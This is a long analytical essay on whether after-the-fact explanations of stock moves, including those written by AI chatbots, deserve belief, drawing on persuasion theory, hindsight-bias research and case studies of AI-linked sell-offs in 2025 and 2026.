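Investors can now ask a chatbot why a share is moving. In *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 Americans who invest their own money and found that 47% had used generative AI to process financial information or inform investment decisions. The sample came from an online survey platform and a mobile brokerage app, so it probably overstates use at the time. They also sorted more than 40,000 questions that customers had asked the app's own chatbot, and the most common type was a request to explain or interpret something.

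*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.7 million questions about shares on a large Chinese AI platform in the first half of 2024. Users asked more questions around company disclosures, but the increase largely followed media coverage. People therefore seem to consult the chatbot after reading press reports more often than they use it instead of them. The tone of the chatbot's answers also correlated with the same day's abnormal returns. The answers may have influenced trading, but the same correlation would appear if the chatbot described falling shares in gloomy terms.

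Ecker and colleagues also found that users were more likely to return after concise answers that pointed in the right trading direction. This feedback does not reward answers for naming the right cause.

*Stock Pattern Assistant (SPA)* (Neela, 2025) describes a program that assembles explanations of share price moves. The program divides a share's price history into runs of consecutive rises or falls. It attaches to each run every recorded event that occurred during the run or within a few trading days of it, typically one to three. A language model then turns the list into a paragraph. Neela instructs the model not to claim that an event caused a move, and allows only phrases such as "coincided with".

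This caution is sensible, but the method is prone to error. With a margin of three days on either side, a three-day run has a nine-day window, in which a company like Nvidia will almost always have some news. The window also includes events after the run ended, which can't have caused it unless the news leaked. Readers may still take "coincided with" to mean "because of".

A summary can affect readers even when it is accurate. The Wall Street Journal places AI-written "Key Points" above some of its articles. The model works from the article's own text, and the newspaper labels the result as machine-written (Roush 2025, *How the WSJ is using artificial intelligence*). Tony Cho, Allen Huang, Joseph Pacelli and Kristina Rennekamp compared articles with and without these summaries. Their sample was 1,734 articles about 158 companies from July 2024 to June 2025, and about a third of the articles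 had a summary (LeCompte, *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries*).

*New Harvard Business School Research Takes Aim At Some Of AI's Biggest Assumptions* (Ethier, 2026) reports that articles with summaries were associated with higher trading volume and stronger price reactions. This comparison alone can't rule out that the Journal gave summaries to stories that would have moved prices more anyway. Cho and co-authors also ran an experiment in which business school students read randomly assigned articles with or without a summary. The summaries seemed to improve comprehension and recall of the full article, and they drew attention to the points they highlighted. Random assignment makes this result firmer, but it concerns reading rather than trading.

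A field experiment in the program of ABFER's *Annual Conference*, a meeting of finance researchers in Asia, found that companies whose virtual conference calls came with AI summaries received 46% more questions from investors. The questions also kept closer to the topics in the summaries. If a summary of a sell-off mentions an AI release but not bond yields, readers will probably ask about the release.

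Chatbots can draw different conclusions from the same news. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave six leading models headlines from 2023 and 2024 about American companies. Each model judged whether the news was good or bad for the company's shares over the next day, week and month, and gave a brief reason. Cheng and colleagues then extracted the chains of cause and effect from these reasons. The models disagreed systematically about which causes and effects a headline contained and whether these would help or hurt the shares.

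When the disagreement was one standard deviation higher, abnormal trading volume was 4.64% higher the next day, and the share's return over the rest of the week was 0.12% lower. Confusing news could produce both patterns without any investor consulting a chatbot. So Cheng and colleagues looked at unexpected ChatGPT outages, which cut off many users without changing the news. The relation between disagreement and later returns was 67% weaker during the outages. Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market* that Lin Pengkai of Singapore Management University separately found that trading volume fell significantly when ChatGPT was down. Together, these results are good evidence that some investors act on what chatbots tell them.

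The effect of AI assistance may depend on where people post. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues found that the tone of AI-assisted posts on Seeking Alpha predicted later returns, a sign that the posts contained useful analysis. On WallStreetBets, a forum known for speculative bets, people turned to AI after surges in buying by retail investors, and their posts were more emotional. Higher trading volume and volatility followed, and the posts may have encouraged more trading.

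None of these researchers tested whether the machines named the right cause. Such a test is hard to design because nobody has a list of the true causes of past price moves. Neela's trial covered four shares over about six months and used sample events, so it could show only that the program produced consistent output. Dehkordi and colleagues came closer by finding that moves an AI model could explain afterwards lasted no longer than moves it could not.

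The disagreement between chatbots at least shows that some of their reasoning is wrong. One of Cheng and colleagues' headlines reported that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and would license its brand there instead. Four models judged this good for the next day's share price, citing AMC's improved liquidity among other reasons, while the models from OpenAI and Google judged it bad because of the lost revenue. For the share price over one month, the OpenAI and Google models switched to good, and the model from the French company Mistral switched to bad.

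## Why a convincing story can almost always be found

The chatbots that disagreed about AMC all gave plausible reasons, so someone who waited for the closing price could have picked whichever reason matched it. The same is possible on most days, because many events happen, most of them could push a price either way, and the person explaining the move chooses which days and which benchmark to use. Finding a plausible story is therefore weak evidence that the story is true.

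### Counting the candidates

Suppose a reporter follows 20 themes, such as interest rates, oil, trade disputes and AI spending, and each has a 10% chance of producing a usable headline on a given day. If the themes are independent, the chance that none produces a headline is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The reporter then has at least one headline on about 88% of days, and two or more on about 61%.

These inputs are illustrative. News comes in clusters, which leaves more days with no news on any theme. If the 20 themes behave like 10 independent ones, the share of days on which a reporter finds something drops from 88% to 65%. With 40 independent themes, it would be 98.5%.

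Reporters don't always use the headlines available to them. Baker and colleagues found that newspapers explain the market's moves on ordinary days much less often than they explain large jumps. Unrelated headlines should be just as common on both kinds of day, so either large moves more often have a real public cause, or reporters search harder for an explanation when the move is large. Both are probably true.

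The 88% figure also limits what a reader can learn from a headline. Take an investor who thinks there is an even chance that public news caused a particular fall. If news did cause it, assume that a reporter is sure to find a matching headline. If news did not cause it, the reporter will still find one 88% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the investor's new probability after reading the headline:

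0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.88) ≈ 53%

The headline has raised the investor's probability by three percentage points. If usable headlines appeared on only 10% of days, the same headline would have raised it to 91%.

All of this assumes that a headline can explain a price move in either direction. If each headline could explain only a rise or only a fall, with half of each kind, a reporter would find a matching one on only 64% of days. But few headlines about AI fit only one direction. Suppose a new model needs a fifth of the computing power for each task. Chip makers sell less per task, but lower costs also attract more use. Total demand for chips falls if use grows less than fivefold and rises if it grows more, and nobody can know on the day of the release which will happen. Commentators who blamed DeepSeek for Nvidia's fall in January 2025 pointed to the lower demand per task. If Nvidia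 had risen, they could have pointed to the extra use.

Ordinary economic news can also support opposite stories. Job losses lower expected profits, but they also make interest rate rises less likely. The share in the earlier example, which will pay $4 next year, is worth $100 with growth of 4% and a discount rate of 8%. If job losses take 0.2 points off growth and 0.3 points off the discount rate, the share is worth about $102.60. If they take 0.3 points off growth and 0.2 off the discount rate, it is worth about $97.60. Investors' assumptions can easily shift by a tenth of a point, which is too small a change for anyone to measure, so the same jobs report can explain a gain or a loss.

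The reporter also chooses the period. A share may be down 2% on the day, up 5% on the month and flat since its last results, and each figure suits a different story. A reporter who also accepts the previous day's news has 40 chances of a headline instead of 20. The reporter can choose the benchmark too. If a chip maker falls 4% while other chip shares fall 6%, one writer can report that AI fears hit the company and another that it held up well.

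### Which story a listener accepts

A large supply of stories doesn't explain why people believe a particular one. The economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam offer a theory of this in *Using Models to Persuade* (2021). In their theory, a persuader and a listener see the same facts, and the persuader can't hide or invent any. The persuader can only propose a way of interpreting them, which they call a model and which amounts to a story. The listener already has a default interpretation and a prior, a belief about the state of the world before seeing the facts.

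The fit of a story is the probability it gives to the facts, averaged over the listener's prior:

fit = Σ prior(state) × P(facts | state, story)

The listener adopts the new story if its fit is at least as high as that of the default. This rule limits how far a persuader can move anyone. By Bayes' rule, a listener who has adopted a story believes in a given state with probability

new belief = prior × P(facts | state, story) / fit(story)

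The probability in the numerator can't exceed 1. The story's fit can't be lower than the default's, or the listener would have rejected it. Therefore

new belief ≤ prior / fit(default)

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance that demand for AI is peaking, and chip shares then fall. If the investor's default view gave such a fall a 50% probability, no story the investor accepts can raise the 30% above 0.3/0.5 = 60%. In the story that reaches 60%, the fall was certain if demand is peaking and had a probability of about 29% if it isn't. The story's fit, meaning the overall probability it gives the fall, is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.29, or about 0.5, which matches the default. The investor would reject the claim that the fall proves demand is peaking, because it implies that the fall could not have happened otherwise, which makes its fit at most 0.3.

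Now suppose the fall was so large that it had a probability of 0.05 under the default view. The formula then gives 600%, which is no limit. The claim that the fall proves demand is peaking still has a fit of 0.3, but this is now six times the default's, so an investor who follows the rule adopts the claim and becomes certain of it. In general, there is no limit when the default's fit is no higher than the prior.

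Schwartzstein and Sunderam get the same pattern in their own example, in which a broker wants to sell a fund that did well last year. The client thinks that 20% of such funds are good, and that a good fund has a 75% chance of a high return and a bad one 25%. The default's fit, which is the probability of a high return under these beliefs, is therefore 35%. On their own, the client would put the chance that this fund is good at 43%. The broker can raise that to as much as 57%, which is enough for a client who buys above 50%. If the client had thought only 10% of such funds were good, the broker could raise the chance to at most 33% and would not make the sale. But if the fund's return was very high, which has a probability of only 7% under the default, the broker can convince the client that the fund is certainly good.

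This is why surprising moves leave the most room for stories. "Prices fluctuate" explains a 0.5% fall well, but it gives an 8% fall a very low probability, so almost any story in which the fall had to happen will fit better. An analyst who says a crash was partly chance may be right but will still lose the argument under this rule. Schwartzstein and Sunderam therefore expect persuaders to be most active around extreme events, such as a company's unusually good or bad results.

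A false story can fit the data better than the true one even when nothing extreme has happened. In another of their examples, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded, although the chance of success was the same throughout. An investor who knows the chance was constant, and who initially considered every success rate equally likely, puts the sixth company's chance of success at 57%. A persuader argues that something changed after the second failure, so only the three successes count, and the estimate rises to 80%. The entrepreneur's record has a probability of 1.7% under the true account and 8.3% under the false one. The false story fits five times better because the persuader chose the break after seeing the results. Anyone who says that AI has changed the rules for technology shares, and dates the change to the start of a rally, has the same advantage.

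Analysts who choose an explanation after seeing a price chart can draw opposite advice from it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam reproduce two analyses of Amazon's share price in January 2019. One firm recommended buying because the price was near a level at which buyers had stepped in before. Another analyst recommended selling because the price had dropped out of a pattern that traders call "head and shoulders". Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculated that the price history was four times as likely under the first firm's explanation as under a random walk, in which past prices don't help predict the next move. But the firm had set its key price levels after looking at that history.

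If persuaders with opposite interests compete, the theory predicts that listeners learn nothing. Each persuader needs a story that fits the facts better than the other's, and the story that fits best is one in which the facts were bound to happen whatever the state of the world. Such facts give listeners no reason to change their minds, so they return to their prior belief, which is 50% in the entrepreneur example. A televised debate between an optimist and a pessimist about AI shares could likewise leave viewers with an explanation for the week's moves but no better idea of what comes next.

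The theory depends on strong assumptions. The bound is exact only for a listener who will consider any story, an assumption Schwartzstein and Sunderam call unrealistic. Their listeners also can't think up their own stories, ignore the persuader's motives, and don't allow for the persuader having seen the outcome first. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold when listeners are somewhat more sceptical.

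*Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) models a sender who reveals variables to a receiver who doesn't initially know how they are connected. To establish a true causal link, the sender often needs to reveal only one or two well-chosen variables. To persuade the receiver that no link exists, the sender must reveal every common cause of the two things. By analogy, one chart may be enough to convince people that an AI release moved chip shares, while a sceptic would have to show them the bond yields, the fund withdrawals and everything else that could explain the coincidence. But the paper also cites a 2025 study in which Ambuehl and Thysen found that people are very good at spotting and rejecting causal models that the data contradict. Investors may therefore be much more vulnerable to the many stories that fit the facts than to those that contradict them.

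### Advisers, investors and an invented company

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory with paid volunteers online. Each volunteer playing an adviser was paired with one playing an investor, and both saw whether an invented company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once during that time, and that its chance of success had changed at that point. Investors had to estimate the current chance of success and could expect to earn more if they were accurate.

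Before the investor answered, the adviser sent claims about the year of the change and the chances of success before and after it. A third of the advisers did better if the investor's estimate was accurate, a third if it was high and a third if it was low. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had.

In one version, with 360 participants, the advisers knew the true figures. In a second version, with 360 different people, the advisers had only the ten-year record, and the investors knew that. In both, investors whose adviser wanted a high estimate gave higher estimates than those whose adviser wanted a low one. The second version is more telling because the advisers had no private information and could only offer an interpretation.

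The advisers who wanted a high estimate gave the current chief executive a higher success rate and the previous one a lower rate, which made the record look like a turnaround. Barron and Fries give the example of a company whose true success rate fell from 66% to 50% after year six. An adviser can claim that the rate rose from 33% to 72% after year three, and the record will seem to support the claim. Moving the date of the change misleads in the same way as choosing the window for a share price.

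The 360 people in the second version then played further rounds in which a computer sent the investor a rival message. In the first of these rounds, the computer's message was true, and investors chose the human adviser's account 49% of the time. That is about the rate expected from guessing, and a third of the advisers had every reason to be honest, so the result is evidence that investors couldn't recognize the truth, not that they preferred a falsehood.

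In later rounds the computer always gave the true current success rate, but Barron and Fries varied whether its account of the past fitted the record well or badly. A well-fitting account made investors 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's message. Since the claim about the present was always the same, the better explanation of the past must have made the difference. The effect was modest. The theory predicts that investors will always pick the better-fitting story, but they did not, which Barron and Fries attribute partly to noise in people's decisions. Competition also helped somewhat, because advisers made less biased claims when their rival's account fitted the record well.

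Barron and Fries also tested three ways of protecting investors, including revealing each adviser's incentives and asking investors to form their own view of the record first. None brought the average investor closer to the truth. Professional investors might do better, since the experiment involved a few pounds and a fictional company, but they also have to interpret much messier records than ten successes and failures.

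### Knowing how it turned out

Investors looking back on a sell-off already know the outcome, so they tend to overstate how predictable it was. This is called hindsight bias. In the classic study, Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (1975), students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. For some students, the passage ended with a sentence giving one of the four as the true outcome, and for most of them that sentence was false.

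In all 24 comparisons, students who had read about an outcome rated it as more likely than students who had read only the passage. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. Among English-speaking students, those who had read only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. The effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely beforehand, which fits Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory that surprising events leave more room for stories.

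Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one group of students, those who believed the British had won rated the sentence's relevance at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. An investor who has just watched AI shares fall may likewise remember last month's warning about data center costs as decisive and forget the optimistic sales forecast from the same week.

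Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. They could hardly do it, and knowing the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by an average of 9.2 points. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also collected predictions about President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked the same people to recall their predictions. For events they believed had happened, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. So an investor who honestly reports having expected a crash may be wrong.

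Replications have given mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's experiment, in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants. They found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In a second study with 608 people, they found an effect of 0.40 in judgments about future results. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between the groups. The effect was 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. An effect as large as Chen and colleagues' should have shown up in a sample of that size. Hindsight bias probably exists, but its strength may depend heavily on the materials and the people tested.

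Hindsight bias can cost investors money because it hides surprises. Suppose an investor expects a share to move by 2% on its results and it moves by 6%. The investor should conclude that the share is riskier than it seemed. But if the investor now remembers having expected 5%, the move is hardly a surprise and the estimate of risk stays too low. *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance* (Biais and Weber, 2009) found this pattern among 66 students in Mannheim, whose hindsight bias lowered their estimates of volatility. Among 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt, those with more hindsight bias performed worse. That is a correlation, and the bias may go along with some other weakness, though the result held when Biais and Weber controlled for overconfidence and experience.

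It can be reasonable to revise a judgment after the event. Fischhoff granted that someone who has seen several similar conflicts can properly learn from how the latest one ended. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (2023), Groß, Kreis and colleagues reported that hindsight bias appeared alongside better estimates for things people had not judged before. People who look back on an AI sell-off may therefore be learning about AI shares while also misremembering what they expected.

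### When a story found afterwards deserves belief

An explanation found after the fact can still be true. Accident investigators often correctly explain crashes that nobody predicted, because they can check an explanation against facts other than the crash itself, such as cockpit recordings and the state of the wreckage. The counting argument shows only that matching the price move is almost no evidence for a story, so any confidence in the story has to come from elsewhere.

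The best source is a statement made in advance. Suppose an analyst writes in December that if a Chinese lab releases a model as good as the leading American ones at a tenth of the cost, Nvidia will trail other chip shares by at least three points over the next two days. The analyst has fixed the theme, direction, window and benchmark, and can't change them later to fit what happened. Experimental economists have begun to register their hypotheses publicly before collecting data for much the same reason. Market reporters can rarely do this because they don't know tomorrow's news, but they could write down general rules about how certain kinds of news should affect certain shares and check how often the rules hold.

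One way to test a story written after the close is to ask what its writer would have said if the price had gone the other way. Deutscher's suggestion that OpenAI's smaller funding round might be good for Anthropic fitted Anthropic's gain on December 4. Had Anthropic closed slightly down, as it stood a few hours earlier, a reporter could have written that OpenAI's weak sales were a bad sign for every AI developer. If the writer would have switched accounts, the closing price supports neither. It supports the first only if a fall in Anthropic's price would have led the writer to drop the idea that OpenAI's trouble helps Anthropic.

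A true story should also have consequences beyond the move it explains. If investors sold chip makers because they expect fewer orders, companies that buy computing power should do better than those that sell it, and analysts should start cutting their forecasts for chip sales. If funds sold because they needed cash, the shares they owned should have fallen most, whether or not the companies had anything to do with AI. Such facts can shift a belief much further than a headline. If a pattern of winners and losers has an 80% chance of appearing when the story is true and a 20% chance when it is false, seeing it would move the investor who reached 53% to about 82%.

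This works only if the investor chooses the pattern before looking. As with headlines, someone who checks ten independent patterns, each with a 20% chance of appearing by luck, has an 89% chance of finding at least one even if the story is false.

Fresh data avoid the problem. A story written on a Friday evening can be tested fairly against the following month's data because it wasn't fitted to them. If the report on OpenAI's sales moved CoreWeave's stock on December 4, then the next surprise about OpenAI's sales should move it too, and by more than it moves the stocks of companies that don't depend on OpenAI. Ten or twenty such episodes would be much stronger evidence than one.

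## Three AI sell-offs and their competing explanations

Three falls in AI-linked shares left enough evidence to compare the explanation given at the time with competing ones. Nvidia lost a sixth of its value on one Monday in January 2025, software shares slumped in February 2026, and AI shares dragged down the American market in November and December 2026. Each time, closing prices alone fit several explanations, but the order of events, later prices, and which shares rose or fell can rule some of them out.

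### Nvidia and DeepSeek, January 2025

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company at the time. Reporters attributed the fall to DeepSeek, which had apparently matched the best American models at a small fraction of the cost. By this explanation, Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI companies could do the same work with fewer of them.

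The dates don't fit this account well. DeepSeek released its V3 model on December 26, 2024, and said in the technical report that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Nvidia's shares closed at a record high eleven days later. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivaled OpenAI's o1, on January 20, when American markets were closed for a holiday. Nvidia then rose from about $138 to about $143 over the four trading days before the crash. Some of that gain probably came from the Stargate project, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centers, so the rise doesn't prove that investors dismissed R1. But investors had a week to sell Nvidia on the news, and its price did not fall overall.

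One competing explanation is delayed attention. Over the weekend before the crash, DeepSeek's chatbot became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". Someone who had read DeepSeek's papers learned almost nothing new about chips from this, but did learn that millions of other people had now heard the story, which could be reason enough to sell before they did. Delayed attention explains the timing of the crash better than R1's release does, but it doesn't explain why the loss was so large. If well-informed investors had judged the news harmless a week earlier, they should have bought the shares that latecomers were selling.

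Some funds may have had to sell. Many owned the same group of AI shares, including the power companies that supply data centers, and a fund that has borrowed money must often sell everything when one large holding falls. Vistra, a power producer, fell about 28% that day and Constellation Energy about 21%, both more than Nvidia. Fewer chips would need less electricity, so the DeepSeek story would also explain a fall in power companies, but it doesn't easily explain why they fell further than Nvidia.

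Some selling is forced, because a fund that promises twice Nvidia's daily return has to reset its position every day. If it has $5 billion of investors' money, it holds $10 billion of exposure to Nvidia. After a 17% fall, the exposure is worth $8.3 billion and the investors' money $3.3 billion. The fund then needs only $6.6 billion of exposure, so it sells $1.7 billion. Investors traded roughly $100 billion of Nvidia shares that day, so even a few funds of this size would have accounted for only a small part of the selling.

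Short selling is the weakest of the competing explanations. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and they had bet against only about 1% of Nvidia's shares. Bets placed weeks earlier would not have pushed the price down on January 27. The investor Bill Ackman publicly wondered whether the hedge fund behind DeepSeek had bet against Nvidia, but nobody has published evidence that it did. *The Short Case for Nvidia Stock*, an essay by the former investment analyst Jeffrey Emanuel, circulated widely that weekend and may have persuaded some owners to sell.

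The best evidence for the DeepSeek story is how other stocks moved. Apple rose about 3% and Meta about 2%, while Broadcom, another chip designer, fell 17%. The S&P 500 lost only about 1.5%, and most of its members rose. A scare about the economy would have hurt far more companies, and cheap AI should help those that use it without selling the hardware. Microsoft and Alphabet fit less well, since they also spend heavily on chips yet fell about 2% and 4%. That may be because both rent out computing power, but nobody had written down that distinction beforehand.

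When Nvidia rose 9% the next day, a more optimistic explanation became popular. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use because they made steam power worth using for more purposes. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had applied this "Jevons paradox" to AI in a post before the market opened on Monday, so the argument had been available throughout the crash.

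By February 20, Nvidia was back at about $140. It fell below $100 in April amid alarm about American tariffs, then in June passed its level from before the DeepSeek crash. In the quarter that ended in April, its sales were 69% higher than a year earlier, and the feared drop in orders had not come. Selling in January could still have been reasonable, because a price can fall in response to a risk that never materializes. The higher sales also do not prove Jevons right, because cloud companies might have bought the chips even if DeepSeek had never existed.

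A headline can imply four claims, and the one about the order of events holds only if the news was the weekend's burst of attention, because DeepSeek's models had been public for too long to be the news themselves. DeepSeek likely caused much of the gap in returns between Nvidia and companies like Apple, given how the losses were distributed. It is doubtful that DeepSeek caused the whole 17% fall, because the price recovered quickly and the forced selling had little to do with DeepSeek's merits. Nobody has shown that the crash was foreseeable. Emanuel's essay came out before it but gave no date or price that could be checked.

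### Software shares and Claude Cowork, February 2026

A year later, on Friday, January 30, 2026, Anthropic released a set of plugins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent that does office work such as sorting files and drafting documents. One plugin handled routine legal tasks such as reviewing contracts. On Tuesday, February 3, shares in software and information companies fell, and Bloomberg put the loss at about $285 billion. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell about 16%. The explanation at the time was that investors worried AI would work so well that customers would soon use Claude instead of paying for specialized software.

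Reuters reported that the S&P 500's software and services index fell on February 4 for the sixth session in a row, so the losing streak began on January 28, two days before Anthropic released the plugins. On January 29, Microsoft fell 10% after its quarterly results, and SAP and ServiceNow also fell sharply after theirs. Microsoft's investors were worried partly about how much it was spending on AI and how slowly that spending was paying off.

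That worry is nearly the opposite of the one behind the fall in Thomson Reuters. Microsoft's critics doubted that AI would earn enough, while investors who sold shares in legal publishers thought AI would soon replace a profitable product. Both can be true, for instance if AI destroys software companies' profits without earning much for anyone else. But reporters combined both worries into a single story about AI and software, which made the evidence for the plugin explanation look stronger than it was.

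The plugins plausibly explain part of the fall on February 3. RELX and Wolters Kluwer, the other large legal publishers, fell about 14% and 13%, much more than the typical software company. A general retreat from software would not have hit legal publishers so much harder. The delay again weakens the explanation, since investors could have sold on Monday and most of the fall came on Tuesday. It is also unclear what investors had learned. The plugins consisted largely of written instructions for a model that was already on sale, so investors were probably surprised less by what Claude could do than by Anthropic's willingness to compete with companies that sell finished products.

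Over the following weeks, reporters linked a series of other falls to AI products.

| Date in February 2026 | Product or announcement | Shares that fell |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | An app from the comparison site Insurify that shows insurance quotes in ChatGPT | Insurance brokers: Willis Towers Watson −12%, Arthur J. Gallagher −10%, Aon −9% |
| 10 | A tax-planning tool from the start-up Altruist | Wealth managers: Raymond James −9%, LPL −8%, Charles Schwab −7% |
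| 20 | Claude Code Security, which looks for flaws in software | Security firms: Okta −9%, CrowdStrike −8%, Cloudflare −8% |
| 23 | An Anthropic post about using Claude to modernize programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use | IBM −13%, its worst day since 2000 |

Reporters chose these cases by starting from the falls in share prices, so together they are less persuasive than they look. Companies announced many other AI products that month, and a fair test would include the ones that no fall followed. The cases also vary a lot in quality.

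The explanation for IBM's fall is probably the weakest of the three as an account of new information. IBM had offered its own AI tool for translating COBOL since 2023, so the idea that AI could do this work was not news. The whole market also fell on February 23, amid fresh uncertainty about tariffs and a widely shared essay that imagined AI causing an economic crisis by 2028. Anthropic's post could still have had an effect. A 13% fall in one large company on a day when the market lost about 1% needs a cause specific to that company, and nobody has proposed a better one. But IBM's earlier tool suggests investors were reacting to a reminder that the threat existed.

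The security firms' losses don't match their exposure to Anthropic's product. Claude Code Security searches a program's code for mistakes. Okta mainly manages logins, and CrowdStrike mainly detects intruders on running computers. Investors apparently sold security stocks without distinguishing between them. Anthropic's release could still have caused the fall, but this pattern is hard to reconcile with a careful revision of each company's future profits.

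Nine months later the same firms were rising on days when AI shares fell. On November 19, 2026, Palo Alto Networks gained 6.4% after raising its forecast, while the S&P 500 lost 2%. CrowdStrike, Okta and Zscaler were up 3% to 5% that afternoon, according to *Wall St slides as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI trade optimism* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. SentinelOne, another security company, jumped on December 4 after it reported better sales than expected and raised its outlook. In security software, at least, the feared loss of customers had not appeared in reported results. Oracle was at its lowest price in more than three years on December 4, but reporters linked that to worries about the data centers it is building, so one explanation no longer fit all software shares.

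The claim about the order of events therefore holds only for the sharp fall on February 3, not for the February slump as a whole. The plugins probably caused some of that day's losses, mostly at the legal publishers. They can't explain the three sessions of losses that began on January 28, because two of those sessions ended before the release. To foresee the slump from public information, an investor would have had to predict which of many product launches investors would react to.

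### Anthropic's debut and the November crash

The third sell-off lasted much longer, and reporters offered more causes for it. Nvidia, the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 all peaked on October 6, 2026. By November 20 they had fallen 47.5%, 17.9% and 11.6%, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). The decline was well under way before the events that headline writers later blamed for it. ABC15's *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described a steep fall in data center shares on November 5, a week before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an undisclosed affair and two weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

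| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Causes that reporters named |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 16 | −1.8% | −2.3% | Huang's resignation |
| November 19 | −2.0% | −2.3% | Anthropic's debut; interest rate worries |
| November 20 | −3.6% | −5.3% | Anthropic's slide, Nvidia's troubles, borrowing costs, politics, panic |
| December 4 | −1.5% | −2.4% | Nvidia's late accounts; OpenAI's sales |

The Nasdaq's fall on November 16 left it more than 10% below its record, the usual definition of a correction. *Wall Street slumps on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results, Anthropic IPO* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, attributed that day's losses to Huang's departure. The next day Nvidia published strong results and raised its sales outlook, but its shares kept falling. Investors had apparently become more pessimistic about later years or begun to demand a higher return. A leadership crisis could cause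 either change, as could doubts about whether Nvidia's customers will ever earn back what they spend.

The length of the losing streak depends on the source. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026), which carried Reuters' closing report, counted November 19 as the S&P 500's fifth straight loss. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) counted it as the sixth, and CBS News' *6 reasons stocks are falling, and what you should do about it* counted the next day as the seventh. The Xinhua and CBS News counts agree and put the first loss on November 12, the day Huang resigned. Reuters' count would start the streak a day later, so tying it to Huang depends on using the earlier date.

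Anthropic's initial public offering was the largest on record, raising about $81 billion at $83 a share. On November 19 the shares opened at $111.50 shortly before noon, peaked at $115.10 and closed 17% above the offer price. Reuters reported that afternoon that the debut had set off a broad sell-off by failing to calm fears about AI. This explanation is hard to test because the shares were still well above their offer price, and a debut of any size can be said to "fail to revive" a sector that falls.

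The losses that day do not look like a scare about AI. In the early afternoon, health care and consumer staples had each lost 1.8%, while technology had lost 1%. Xinhua reported that all eleven sectors closed lower, with the largest losses in consumer discretionary (which includes retailers and car makers) and health care. Some AI shares fell much further, but there was separate news about those companies. AMD lost almost 8% after Hunterbrook, an investigative outlet, disclosed that its affiliated fund was betting against the company.

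Xinhua attributed the day's selling to fear of further interest rate rises, which would at least affect every sector. But the Federal Reserve had released the minutes of its October meeting the afternoon before, and traders already considered a quarter-point rise in December almost certain, with about a 6% chance of a half-point rise. Even if that 6% chance was entirely new, it added only 0.015 percentage points to the expected rate. By Bernanke and Kuttner's estimate, a surprise of that size should lower share prices by about 0.06%. Traders may also have revised their expectations for 2027, but any change in the December odds was much too small to explain a 2% fall.

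Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted by Reuters, proposed a third cause, that some investors sold other shares to buy Anthropic's. He therefore declined to read much into that day's trading. His account fits the breadth of the selling, but the IPO was probably too small to explain most of the fall. If Gabaix and Koijen are right that moving $1 out of the market lowers its value by about $5, and if absorbing $81 billion of new shares works the same way, the rest of the market would lose about $400 billion. The S&P 500, whose companies are worth something like $60 trillion, fell 5.5% over November 19 and 20, a loss of more than $3 trillion. The IPO would account for about an eighth of that, or about a fifth at the top of Gabaix and Koijen's range. Investors also knew that the IPO was coming and could have sold earlier.

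On November 20, by contrast, AI companies bore the worst losses. Nvidia lost 14%, Micron, Broadcom and AMD each lost roughly 12% to 14%, and Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% to $88.91. The Dow Jones index, which has less technology in it, lost 1.9%.

Reports published during that day show how the explanations followed the price. At 7:18 a.m. in New York, Dow Jones Newswires' *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026), carried by Morningstar, reported that Nasdaq futures were down 1.3% and already cited fears about financing costs, excessive spending and new laws. Shortly before noon, Scripps News carried an AP story headlined *US stocks waver as tech sell-off continues and Anthropic falls* (2026). At 12:59 p.m. the analyst Luke Lango wrote that money was leaving technology, "not the market", and noted that the Dow and the equal-weighted S&P 500 were both up. Three hours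 later the Nasdaq had closed down 5.3%, and the Dow was down too.

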